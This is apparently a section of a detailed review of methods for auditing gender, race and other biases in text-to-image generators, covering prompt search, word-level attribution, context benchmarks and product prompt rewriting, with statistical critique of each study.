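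Plitsis and colleagues call their method Bias-Guided Prompt Search. The auditor first chooses a target, such as men. Mistral 7B then writes the prompt one token at a time, with the same opening phrase and instructions as for the unguided set. The program uses beam search, which keeps several unfinished prompts at once. At each step it scores ten continuations of each of ten unfinished prompts and keeps the best ten of the 100. A prompt can have up to 20 tokens.

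The score for a prompt *s* and a target attribute *a* is

*J(s)* = log *P(s)* + λ log *P(a | s)*

where *P(s)* is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, and *P(a | s)* is the estimated probability that a picture made from it shows the attribute. The first term favours fluent text that follows the instructions. The second favours prompts that produce men.

The number λ sets how much fluency the search will give up for more skew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one continuation gives 60% men and another gives 90%, but the language model assigns the second a probability 150 times lower. The second then scores about 5 points lower on fluency, since log 150 is about 5, and λ × log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4 × λ, higher on skew. With λ at 10, the gain is only about 4, so the search prefers the first continuation, but with λ at 100 the gain is about 40, so it prefers the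 second.

A small classifier predicts the gender from the activations in the generator's middle layer when the picture is half made, because making 100 sets of finished pictures at every step would take too long. The program averages this prediction over ten random seeds so that the result doesn't depend on just one. Each prompt still takes about 20,000 passes through the generator's network, or 2.4 minutes on a high-end chip.

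The method therefore works only for auditors who can read the generator's activations. They can do this with open models such as Stable Diffusion, but not with a commercial product that returns only pictures. Auditors also need to train a classifier for each generator and attribute.

### Search against a simple instruction

Plitsis and colleagues evaluated the prompts found by the search in the same way as the templates and the unguided prompts, using new pictures and an image classifier that the search had not used. The main comparison is with the prompts that Mistral wrote when told only to favour one gender.

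| Target | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuned version | DiffLens version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Instruction only | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Men | Search, λ = 10 | 76% | 64% | 45% |
| Men | Search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |
| Women | Instruction only | 46% | 41% | 65% |
| Women | Search, λ = 10 | 43% | 42% | 67% |
| Women | Search, λ = 100 | 66% | 42% | 71% |

The fine-tuned version produced 49% men with template prompts, so the 76% is good evidence that its debiasing does not extend to every neutral-looking prompt. DiffLens produced too few men with ordinary prompts, but the search found prompts that made it produce too many.

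But the instruction alone did better than the search at λ = 10 for men on the original generator, and came within the margin of error of the search at λ = 100 on the fine-tuned one. The instruction is a single sentence and needs no access to activations. The search was more useful when it worked against a generator's defaults, as with women on the original generator (66% versus 46%) and men on DiffLens (67% versus 46%).

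The results on other generators are just as mixed. On Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, the search reached 95% men and 83% women, compared with 90% and 50% for the instruction. On two generators from 2024, the instruction did better, with 81% men on Flux and 79% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with at most 68% and 71% for the search. To save computing time, the researchers used one random starting point instead of ten for these two, which may have weakened the search.

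For race, the search raised the share of Black people in the original generator's images to 27%, from 5% with the instruction. On the fine-tuned version, a search for prompts that favour white people produced 41% white people, less than the 48% from unguided prompts. A search can miss a skew that unguided prompts reveal, so the largest skew it finds may not be the largest the generator produces.

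### Holding the occupation fixed

The results in the previous section do not separate the effect of wording from the effect of the jobs the language model chose. In another test, Plitsis and colleagues removed the effect of job choice by setting the occupation in advance and letting the search add only the words after it.

| Occupation | Men, unguided | Men, search for men | Women, unguided | Women, search for women |
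|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 62% | 77% | 34% | 70% |
| Doctor | 67% | 82% | 33% | 78% |
| Engineer | 73% | 84% | 21% | 68% |
| Librarian | 53% | 75% | 39% | 75% |
| Nurse | 40% | 61% | 52% | 87% |
| Scientist | 69% | 83% | 29% | 64% |

For all six jobs, the added words could make either gender a clear majority in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images. This is stronger evidence about the effect of wording than the overall averages, although some additions, such as a red dress for the engineer, come close to specifying the gender.

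The researchers also searched for prompts about a person with an object, doing an activity, in some context or in a place. For activities, the share of men rose from 35% to 73%, and the share of women fell from 35% to 7%. For objects, much of the apparent success came from finding prompts that put a visible person in the picture. The unguided prompts gave 10% men and no women, presumably because most of the pictures showed no face that the classifier could label. The search for men gave 54% men and 26% women, so the share of men among pictures with a labelled gender fell from 100% to about 68%.

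The researchers compared the search's vocabulary with that of the unguided prompts to see how the search creates a skew. The search replaced about half of the words, and raised the share of men mainly by adding new words associated with men rather than repeating existing ones. The researchers then compared the average share of men for prompts with and without each word. "Engineer", "mechanic" and "focusing" were associated with men, while "librarian", "gardener" and "creating" were associated with women.

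These are correlations, so a word that appeared only in prompts about mechanics would be associated with men whatever its own effect. Adding a phrase to a prompt while keeping the job the same is more informative. For "scientist", adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

### Leaks and unreadable prompts

The easiest way to get pictures of women is to write "her" in the prompt, so a stronger search (higher λ) is more likely to produce prompts that reveal the gender, a problem called attribute leakage. In the gender tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its debiased versions, at most 3% of prompts revealed the gender at λ = 10, compared with 10% to 22% at λ = 100. On Stable Diffusion XL, the rate reached 36% in the search for women at λ = 200.

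Before generating images, Plitsis and colleagues removed the leaks they detected, and the few their filter missed could hardly account for a result like 91% men. Clothing and other gendered descriptions, which the filter could miss, are a bigger concern.

They also tested a gradient-based search called PEZ, which has no language model to keep the text readable. It starts from the numerical representations of a few extra tokens, calculates which small changes would raise the classifier's output, and moves each representation to the nearest real token. One result was "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". In the gender tests, perplexity ranged from about 1,400 to 2,700, compared with 50 to 164 for the guided search. Between 93% and 100% of the PEZ prompts also gave the gender away, leaving few or none usable. Leaks were less common in the race tests, but the prompts were just as unreadable. PEZ may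 be useful for attacking a generator, but not for learning which ordinary requests it handles badly.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) found a similar trade-off in the reverse task, where a program is given a prompt and its pictures and searches for words that name what the pictures add. In a test on ordinary photographs, two gradient-based methods matched words to pictures best according to CLIP, but a gradient-free evolutionary method recovered more words that described the picture. Even that method scored only 0.114 on a scale where 1 means that every word clearly fits, so its output is at best a list of suggestions for a person to check.

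### Evolving prompts with MineTheGap

Unlike Bias-Guided Prompt Search, *MineTheGap* doesn't need an attribute to look for. It uses only the finished images, so it could in principle run on a closed product that allows thousands of requests.

The language model Llama 3.1 8B starts the search by writing 15 prompts of up to eight words. The generator makes 15 pictures for each prompt, and Llama writes 15 variations of the prompt that spell out different ways to interpret it. For "a photo of a doctor", the variations include a female doctor and a doctor in a busy emergency room. The program scores the prompts and keeps the five most biased. Llama then writes two altered versions of each, for instance changing the doctor to a dentist, and adds five new prompts to complete the next round. A run of 25 rounds generates 5,625 pictures.

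The score is based on the CLIP similarity between every variation and every picture. For each variation, the program finds the most similar picture, then takes the fourth-lowest of these 15 similarities. It does the same for each picture, finding the most similar variation. The score is the average of the two values divided by the mean similarity of all 225 pairs. A lower score means more bias.

A smaller, invented example uses the lowest match instead of the fourth-lowest. Suppose the variations are "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", and similarity is 0.28 when the gender matches and 0.24 when it does not. If one picture shows a woman and the other a man, every variation and every picture has a match at 0.28. The mean similarity is 0.26, so the score is 0.28 / 0.26, or 1.08. If both pictures show men, the best match for "a female doctor" is only 0.24. Averaging 0.24 with 0.28 gives 0.26,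 and dividing by the mean, which is still 0.26, gives a lower score of 1.00.

To validate the score, the researchers ranked 40 occupations by bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the ranking with how strongly one gender dominates each job in US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, against 0.64 for *OpenBias*. This advantage is not firm, because they chose CLIP for doing best on this same test, and two alternative models gave 0.63 and 0.62. A more convincing test asked people to compare pictures from a prompt that the search had found with pictures from a random prompt. Most people considered the random prompt's pictures more biased in only four of 40 pairs.

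### What the search found

The researchers ran 50 searches on each of four generators, then tested every generator on the prompts found for the others. From least to most biased, the generators were Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, which is also their order of release, between 2022 and 2024. Each generator showed the most bias on the prompts found for it, so an auditor who searches on one generator and reuses the prompts on another will tend to make the second look less biased.

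The ranking could be right even though the audit of over 100 generators found general-purpose models becoming less biased over time. A generator could become fairer to people while its pictures become more alike in other ways. *MineTheGap* scores everything that could vary in a picture, and most of the gaps it found concerned settings. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell put a dog on grass every time, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up.

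The search can also target social biases if the instructions include requests for prompts about people and for variations in gender, race and age. With these instructions, it found prompts for which FLUX.1 Schnell generated only male scientists and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated only white toddlers with light hair.

*OpenBias* had missed several of the examples. For a person holding a hot dog with onions, it generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the pictures showed no person. For a person in purple and black striped socks, it generated a question about the colour, which the prompt had already given, but the pictures showed only the socks. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the prompt specified them. Comparing whole pictures with varied descriptions can reveal such patterns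 without a question for each one. The researchers chose these examples because their own score rated them as biased, so the examples do not show how often each method misses something.

### Are the variations a fair standard?

The score uses Llama's variations as a sample of what the pictures ought to cover. Of the 15 published variations for "a photo of a doctor", two mention gender, none mentions race, and most of the others describe settings, equipment or activities. A generator that drew only male doctors would fail on one variation, which would barely change the score because it uses the fourth-lowest match. The general search is therefore a poor test for gender and race bias unless the auditor asks for variations in those attributes.

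The score also measures whether something appears, not how often. A generator that shows 14 male doctors and one female doctor does well on this point, because one woman is enough to match "a female doctor".

Some variations contradict the prompt. Those for "a landmark in daylight" include a monument in the rain and a futuristic city in artificial light, so a generator scores worse if it leaves out the artificial light.

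Variations that are too similar cause the opposite problem. In the example with two doctors, if both variations read "a male doctor", the score is 1.00 even when the pictures show one woman and one man. The formula cannot distinguish uniform pictures from uniform text. For a lioness walking in tall grass, Llama's variations include "a landscape of tall grass" and "a sea of tall grass", so the low score may partly reflect how little the variations differ.

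The researchers acknowledge that Llama may be biased. Searches with two other language models found prompts that were more like Llama's than like photo captions. This suggests that the results do not depend on one model, but all three could miss the same things. A fairer standard would be a fixed list of variations, written or checked by humans, with separate results for variations in people, settings and style.

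### What a found prompt proves

A confirmed prompt proves that a generator can produce a strong skew without being asked for one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of adversarial testing as a kind of existence proof and distinguishes it from measurement. One such prompt can refute a claim that a model gives balanced results on all neutral prompts, but it can't support a claim that the model is biased in most of its pictures.

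Failure to find a prompt that reveals bias is weak evidence that an image generator is fair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about adversarial testing in general, noting that testers with limited access or resources often miss problems.

Success rates from different searches are also hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Similarly, a longer search will usually find prompts that reveal more bias, even if the generator is no more biased. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that the success rate depends on the scoring rule. Ranking generators by their worst prompts therefore requires the same search method, number of attempts and scoring rule for each.

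### Checking the result

The first check is to make new pictures with fresh seeds. Suppose a generator is equally likely to show a man or a woman for every prompt. If a search makes ten pictures for each of 1,000 prompts, about 11 prompts will show at least nine men by chance. New pictures for those prompts would split close to evenly between men and women.

The averages in Plitsis and colleagues pass this check because they come from new pictures, but the paper's examples of individual prompts are less reliable. It sorts these prompts into male-biased, female-biased and balanced lists, using at most ten pictures per prompt. Two prompts, about a violinist and a museum curator, appear in both the female-biased and balanced lists with the same result, equivalent to five women and four men.

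Dai and colleagues recommend at least three seeds per prompt for their benchmark, since the lean in one picture correlated at only 0.62 with the lean in another from the same prompt. Three seeds may be enough for an average over hundreds of prompts, but a claim about a single prompt needs far more. With 100 new pictures, a share of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

The second check is to use a separate classifier, because a search may find prompts that confuse the original classifier instead of skewing the pictures. Words about expression can cause this problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested gender classifiers on Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of "unhappy" women. DeepFace labelled only 11.3% of them correctly, compared with 68.7% for "happy" women, but was at least 98.5% accurate on men. A search that used DeepFace could appear to show that sad or serious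 words produce pictures of men when the pictures still showed women.

Other tests are more reassuring. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that FairFace and CLIP classified gender with over 99% accuracy on faces from FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and DeepFace with 93%. But its prompts described groups such as "three Black women", not facial expressions. A classifier's overall accuracy may not apply to pictures from the prompts a search finds, so auditors should have people label a sample of those pictures.

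### Turning a found prompt into a controlled test

Confirming that a prompt produces skewed pictures doesn't show which words cause the skew. To find out, an auditor can change one part of the prompt at a time. Two of the prompts published in Bias-Guided Prompt Search suit this test. Both describe a medical professional in a lab coat in a modern hospital, one with a stethoscope and the other with a clipboard. The stethoscope prompt gave 67% men and the clipboard prompt 30%, but with only nine and ten usable pictures, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. With 200 new pictures per prompt, the margin of error for the difference would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to confirm or reject a 37-point gap.

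If the difference holds, the auditor can try both objects with other jobs and replace the words with synonyms. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used synonyms to check emotion words. Near-synonyms for sadness shifted the faces in the same direction on all eight generators, which makes it less likely that the effect came from a single word.

Developers can also use found prompts for training. In a small preliminary experiment, Plitsis and colleagues gave a debiased version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 extra training on the prompts they had found. On prompts from a search for men at λ = 100, the model then showed 47% men, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary occupation prompts. A developer who trains on found prompts needs new ones for testing.

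To estimate how much an effect matters to users, an auditor needs to know how often users write prompts that produce it. If one in 1,000 requests for a scientist included "with intense focus", the 30-point increase in men would raise men's overall share by only 0.03 points. If a product's prompt-rewriting step added the phrase to every request, the share would rise by the full 30 points.

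## How wording and added detail change the measured bias

The wording of a prompt can change the measured bias even when the occupation stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training data, used four templates for every occupation. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. With 500 pictures per template, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

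Neither prompt hints at gender, so both would pass a check for attribute leakage, but they describe different kinds of photograph. "Portrait" may bring up formal pictures like those on a law firm's website, and "at work" may bring up stock photos of people in offices. Attorneys were also among the occupations with a fairly even gender split in the training images, so the generator may have had only a weak default toward either gender. An auditor who used only one of these templates would have reported a clear skew in one direction, and an auditor who averaged the two would have reported a balance that neither template produced.

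Auditors of language models had already encountered this problem. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded existing template tests by hand, for example by changing the tense or switching to the passive voice. When they tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on four tasks, the rewording changed the average bias scores by between −81% and +162%.

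These two percentages come from different measures. The −81% is from a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer is always "neutral". With the original template, the model gave that answer an average probability 0.037 lower for women than for men. Over three rewordings, the probability averaged 0.007 higher for women. The +162% is from a fill-in-the-blank task, which measured the share of negative traits that the model linked more with men than with women. The large rise in that share, from 21% to 55%, brought it closer to an even split, from 29 points away to 5.

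Some rewordings also had much larger effects than the averages show. On the same fill-in-the-blank task, the form "[person] was [trait]" gave 71%, and "[person] can be described as [trait]" gave 3%. In a test of how positively the model scored sentences about men and women, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the result. Nine removed a significant difference, three created one and one reversed it. RoBERTa does not generate images, so these figures don't predict how much rewording will change the results of an image audit, but they are a good reason to distrust any audit that uses a single sentence.

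### Which word is responsible?

In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) replaced words in a prompt one at a time to find which ones caused a skew. Deleting a word can leave nonsense, such as "a respected at the hospital", so they used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to suggest substitutes. They measured the share of women in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated.

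| Word replaced in "a respected doctor at the hospital" | Women |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| "respected" | 27% |
| "doctor" | 53% |
| "hospital" | 0% |

"Doctor" seems to account for most of the skew towards men. But the substitutes included "nurse" and "administrator" as well as "physician", so the test sometimes changed the job as well as the wording. The sample may also have been as small as 15 pictures per word, since the shares after each replacement are all multiples of one fifteenth. If the true share of women were 16%, 15 pictures would show no women about 7% of the time, so the effect of "hospital" could be due to chance.

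Replacing one word at a time also fails to show which words influence the bias when several words each push the pictures toward the same gender. When Lin and colleagues tested "the CEO of a Fortune 500 company", the pictures showed only men whichever word they replaced, so every word had a measured influence of zero. They identified "CEO" and "company" as influential only when they also replaced words in pairs. Testing pairs takes many more pictures, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length.

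D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *GradBias*, found a way to avoid making new pictures for every word. The generator makes a picture from the full prompt, and a VQA model answers a question about it, such as whether the chef is male or female. The program computes a loss *L*, which is low when the VQA model is confident in its answer. It then works backwards through both models to find how much *L* would change if the numerical representation *e*<sub>i</sub> of each token changed slightly:

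*g*<sub>i</sub> = |∂*L* / ∂*e*<sub>i</sub>|

The program repeats this as the generator refines the picture, then averages the results. A high value means the answer is sensitive to that word. The formula takes the absolute value, so it does not show whether the word favours men or women. Like Bias-Guided Prompt Search, the method cannot run on a closed product.

To test the scores, D'Incà and colleagues took 391 captions covering 11 of the biases that *OpenBias* had found. They deleted one word at a time, generated ten new pictures each time and recorded which deletion changed the VQA answers most. They did not delete function words or any word that names the thing under test, such as "person" for gender.

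| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 36% | 37% | 38% |
| Best alternative method | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| *GradBias* | 49% | 48% | 44% |

*GradBias* picked the most influential word more often than the alternatives, including asking a language model, but it was still wrong more than half the time. Some of these errors may come from the standard it was judged against, which used only ten pictures per deletion, so chance can easily decide which word appears to matter most. The method's main advantage is efficiency, since it does almost as well with one picture as with ten.

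Its scores are most useful for choosing which words to test directly. The researchers ran several such tests on Stable Diffusion XL by replacing the top-scoring word. In "A child is playing on a tennis court", changing "tennis" to "basketball" produced children with darker skin. In "A young child who is eating some food", changing "young" to "beautiful" produced girls instead of boys. A filter for neutral prompts would accept all four versions. The researchers selected these examples and did not publish the shares of images by skin tone or gender, so the examples show that one word can matter but not how often it does.

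### The same job in different places

Kolli and colleagues tested added detail much more systematically in *ContextBias*. Each of their 92 roles appears in 18 prompts, under three conditions. Prompts without context are plain, such as "a photo of a doctor". Prompts with related context add a place that suits the job, such as a clinic, and sometimes a suitable activity. Prompts with unrelated context use everyday places, such as a supermarket or a park. GPT-4o-mini suggested the places and activities, and the researchers removed any that were implausible or likely to add stereotypes.

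The 18 prompts consist of five base sentences, two paraphrases of each and three versions with a different place or activity. The team ran all 1,656 prompts on FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, with ten seeds for each.

The main measure, Bias Intensity, is the concentration score from the first section. It uses the same formula as the *OpenBias* score and runs from 0, when all labels are equally common, to 1, when only one label appears. It measures concentration, not harm, so always drawing bakers in aprons also raises a generator's score.

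Unrelated context raised the score pooled across roles (from 0.452 to 0.499) but lowered the average of the scores for each role (from 0.724 to 0.694). An invented example shows how one change can do both. Without context, 95% of the pictures of welders have warm colours and 95% of the pictures of surgeons have cool ones. Warm and cool colours are equally common overall, so the pooled score is 0, while each job on its own scores 0.71. When a park is added to both prompts, 80% of the pictures of each job have warm colours. The two jobs now look more alike, so the pooled score rises to 0.28, but the pictures of each job vary more, so the score for each job falls to 0.28.

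The score per role matters more for an audit of stereotypes, because a stereotype links an attribute to a particular job. Unrelated settings weakened these links slightly by that measure, and the average for attributes of people fell from 0.757 to 0.721. The paper's main result, that unrelated settings increase concentration, holds only for the pooled score.

Part of the pooled rise may come from the prompts themselves. Related places, such as cockpits and courtrooms, differ by job, while the unrelated ones are everyday places that would suit almost anyone. Pictures set in similar places will share more labels regardless of what the generator has learned about jobs. Consistent with this, related settings lowered the pooled score by 0.027 compared with no context, and unrelated settings gave a score 0.072 higher than related ones. The largest rises from no context to unrelated context were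 in mood and weather.

### Gender across settings

For the strongly skewed jobs, the setting made almost no difference to gender.

| Role | Majority | Share, lowest to highest generator | Largest difference between conditions on any generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | Women | 98–100% | 4.0 points |
| Nurse | Women | 99% | 5.0 points |
| Flight attendant | Women | 99–100% | 5.0 points |
| Carpenter | Men | 97–100% | 6.7 points |
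| Mechanic | Men | 94–100% | 8.0 points |

Each generator made only 30 pictures per role from prompts without context, so one picture changes a result by 3.3 percentage points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain them, because when prompts stated a gender, the automatic labels matched it in at least 99% of pictures on every generator. The labels were far less reliable for some other attributes, and matched the stated skin tone in only half of FLUX.1's pictures.

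Kolli and colleagues also calculate a Context Consistency Score, which divides a label's overall share by one plus the difference between conditions in percentage points. This score exaggerates small differences. For dancers, the label "female" scores 100 on three generators but 19.7 on FLUX.1, where its share was 98% and differed by only 4 points between conditions. The shares and differences are easier to interpret separately.

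The researchers chose their published examples to illustrate stable associations, so the table above does not represent all 92 roles. Even among these examples, weaker skews were less stable. The paper gives gender results for 24 roles on four generators, or 96 cases. The majority gender made up less than 90% of the pictures in seven cases, and its share changed significantly with context in six of those. It changed significantly in only seven of the other 89. For example, men made up 83% of scientists on Stable Diffusion XL and 82% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and both shares changed significantly. On FLUX.1 (96%) and Qwen-Image (100%), the share stayed about the same.

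### Do 93% of associations survive rewording?

In the same paper, Kolli and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the exact wording of the prompt. For every pair of role and label, such as "welder" and "glove", they left out one version of the prompt at a time and ran a chi-squared test for a change in how often the label appeared. They found no significant change for 93.3% of the pairs and concluded that the associations are largely robust to rewording.

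The evidence is much weaker than this percentage suggests, because most of the labels are rare and a test with ten pictures per wording will seldom detect a change in a rare label. On average, a label appeared in 1.2% of the pictures made without context, or 0.12 times per ten pictures. Even if a rewording made such a label five times as common, ten pictures would still contain no example of it more than half the time.

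The p-values suggest the same problem. If rewording changed nothing and the test worked as intended, they would average about 0.5. They averaged 0.72, as one would expect from tests on very small counts. The share of unchanged pairs was also lowest where labels were common:

| Attributes | Average share of pictures with a label | Pairs without a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3% | 95.0% |
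| People | 1.8% | 92.1% |
| Camera | 23.5% | 64.9% |

Camera attributes, such as how tightly the picture frames the person, may be more sensitive to wording, but the test also had far more data on them. Either or both could explain the results in the table.

The 93.3% figure is of little use for gender because the test groups gender with rarer labels such as tattoos and accessories. The shares in the previous table are better evidence. A more informative test of rewording would use only labels that appear in a minimum share of the pictures, such as a fifth. It would also check whether the data rule out a change larger than a set margin, such as 5 points, instead of treating a non-significant result as proof of stability.

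### From a job title to a full description

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (first posted in December 2025 and since revised) adds much more text. Its benchmark, CompBias, has 1,024 prompts in four levels of 256 each:

1. A bare occupation, such as "a civil engineer".
2. The occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "female civil engineer".
3. The same with an activity, such as "a female civil engineer is designing a system".
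4. A long description that the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the bare occupation.

The fourth level builds on the first, not the third. Comparing levels 2 and 3 therefore tests the effect of adding an activity, while comparing levels 1 and 4 tests the effect of adding a full description. Some of the activities have nothing to do with the job, as in a prompt about an old anaesthetist shopping at a store.

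The revised paper covers eight generators, with ten pictures per prompt. A model labels the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the main person. At levels 2 and 3, the audit leaves out whichever attribute the prompt states, so "female civil engineer" counts towards the other three. The score for a prompt is the distance between the observed shares *p(x)* and equal shares over *N* classes, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

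Score = √( Σ (*p(x)* − 1/*N*)² ) / √(1 − 1/*N*)

The score treats every departure from equal shares as bias, and its absolute values are hard to interpret. With only ten pictures, a generator that chose every class with equal probability would still score between about 0.25 and 0.3. The paper also mentions three gender categories. If the third is "unknown", one of the answers open to the labelling model, a perfect split between men and women would score 0.5. Differences between levels are more informative. With InternVL3 as the labelling model, six of the generators scored as follows, averaged over attributes:

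| Generator | Bare occupation | With attribute | With attribute and activity | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

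All six generators scored higher with full descriptions than with bare occupations, by 0.05 on average, but only three rose at every step in between. Adding an activity raised the score by less than 0.01 on average and lowered it on two generators. The paper's conclusion that skew increases with prompt complexity therefore depends mostly on the long descriptions.

### Descriptions that state the answer

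In writing those descriptions, the language model often added a gender or an age that the occupation alone did not specify, according to the paper's appendix. It described a home health aide as "a professional woman in her late 40s" and a credit analyst as a young woman, and used the phrase "his weathered face" for a cab driver. Of seven descriptions published in alphabetical order, one describes an agricultural scientist as a middle-aged man with a beard, another includes the caption "John Doe" beside an actor, and a third puts an accountant in a tie.

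Attribute leakage, where a prompt states the attribute being measured, inflates the bias score. If a prompt says "woman" and the generator follows it, all ten pictures show a woman and the prompt gets the highest possible score for gender. A set of prompts that specifies women and men equally often would score just as high.

SANA's published gender score rose from 0.899 for bare occupations to 0.941 for full descriptions. As a rough estimate, if descriptions that state a gender score 1 and the rest score the same as bare occupations, about 42% of the descriptions would need to state a gender to account for the whole rise. For Qwen-Image, which went from 0.904 to 0.963, the figure is about 61%. Three of the seven examples have a clear gender cue, which makes 42% look possible, but seven are too few to estimate the true share. A separate score for descriptions without such cues would show how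 much of the rise the cues explain.

Ethnicity is different because none of the published descriptions names an ethnic group, yet Qwen-Image's score for it rose from 0.725 to 0.939. This is the best sign in the data that detail itself can narrow the range of people a generator shows. On SANA, however, the score rose only from 0.773 to 0.827. The appendix also gives two different averages for Qwen-Image's full descriptions, 0.881 and 0.908, so its rise in ethnicity score needs confirmation. Scores for appearance fell on both generators, which the averages don't show.

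The higher scores still matter to users if a product expands every request in this way, because those users see the combined effect of the language model and the generator.

### Which results survive a change of wording

The same change in wording can reverse the result for one job and barely affect another, depending on how strong the generator's default is for each. This may help explain why the attorney changes gender and the nurse never does. For example, if a change in wording multiplies the odds of a man by four, the share of men rises from 50% to 80% for one job, but only from 99% to 99.7% for another. A change of the same size in the other direction lowers the original shares to 20% and 96%.

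The weaker skews also moved most in the *ContextBias* data. Similarly, in the search experiments by Plitsis and colleagues, added phrases could tip six jobs towards either gender, and ordinary prompts for those jobs had produced between 40% and 73% men. One template may be enough to show that a generator draws nearly all nurses as women, but for attorneys or scientists, a figure from one template means very little without others to compare it with.

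The choice of added words also matters. Kolli and colleagues removed settings that might carry stereotypes, while D'Incà and colleagues replaced the words that their method had flagged as influential. The stable results in *ContextBias* therefore apply to fairly neutral settings, such as bus stops and libraries. Adding a basketball court or the word "beautiful" to a prompt could still have a large effect.

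The evidence of stability is best for the gender of people in strongly skewed jobs. Setting, mood and framing change readily, as expected when the prompt adds a place. Whether ethnicity is stable remains uncertain, because its CompBias scores vary a great deal between generators and the skin-tone labels in *ContextBias* are unreliable.

Adding detail to the prompt changes some of the generators' rankings but not all. In the CompBias table, SANA and Qwen-Image, which use a language model to interpret the prompt, have the two highest scores at every level of detail. The next section covers the paper's experiments on why. The other four generators change places, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 0.092 with bare occupations to 0.040 with full descriptions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, moves from second-lowest to fourth-lowest. Changing the labelling model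 can also change the order. With GPT-4o as the labeller, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.886 overall, above SANA's 0.859.

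## When the image generator rewrites the prompt

In many current products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. An auditor may send "a photo of a nurse" while the image model receives a paragraph about a woman in blue scrubs. The language model has then already determined some of the details that the audit is meant to measure.

Some products show the revised prompt. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, when an app requests an image through one of the company's general-purpose language models, the model automatically revises the prompt and returns the revised version. In OpenAI's example, the prompt asks for a cat hugging an otter, and the model adds a sentence describing both animals as "cute and friendly".

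Other products hide some or all of the rewritten prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool for the Imagen generators that is on by default for some versions, though developers can turn it off. It returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. An auditor can therefore see how the tool rewrote a short template, but not how it rewrote a long scene description.

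Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, tested Meta's generator Emu through WhatsApp, where they saw only the pictures. When they used a Pakistani phone number to ask for a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. When they used a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. Meta has not confirmed that it uses such information, but something besides the typed prompt evidently affected the pictures.

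SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image use a third arrangement, in which a language model serves as the text encoder. The model reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt, a built-in instruction to give details such as colour and composition. Its internal numbers then guide the picture directly, so there is no rewritten prompt to inspect.

### DALL·E 3 as an early case

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4 rewrote ChatGPT users' requests as prompts for DALL·E 3, filling in details when a request was vague. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted GPT-4's instructions to make it specify more diverse people when the request left this open.

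OpenAI warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning or introduce biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. Describing one person could also change how another looked. In pictures of a violinist beside a guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, while calling the guitarist African had no such effect.

Hammad and Sowah tested DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) in 2024, using prompts such as "a Doctor". Most of the pictures showed women for 28 of the 30 prompts, and women made up 78% of the CEOs. Stable Diffusion XL showed only men as CEOs. The API returned a revised prompt every time. The revised version of "a Doctor" described a South Asian woman in a white coat. When the researchers added a request not to modify the prompt, the revised version described a Middle Eastern man in his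 40s.

They suggest that the rewriting explains the female majority. This is plausible, but OpenAI had found that DALL·E 3 tended to depict women even without the rewriting, at least for early users' requests. Counting how many revised prompts specified a woman would have tested this better than two examples.

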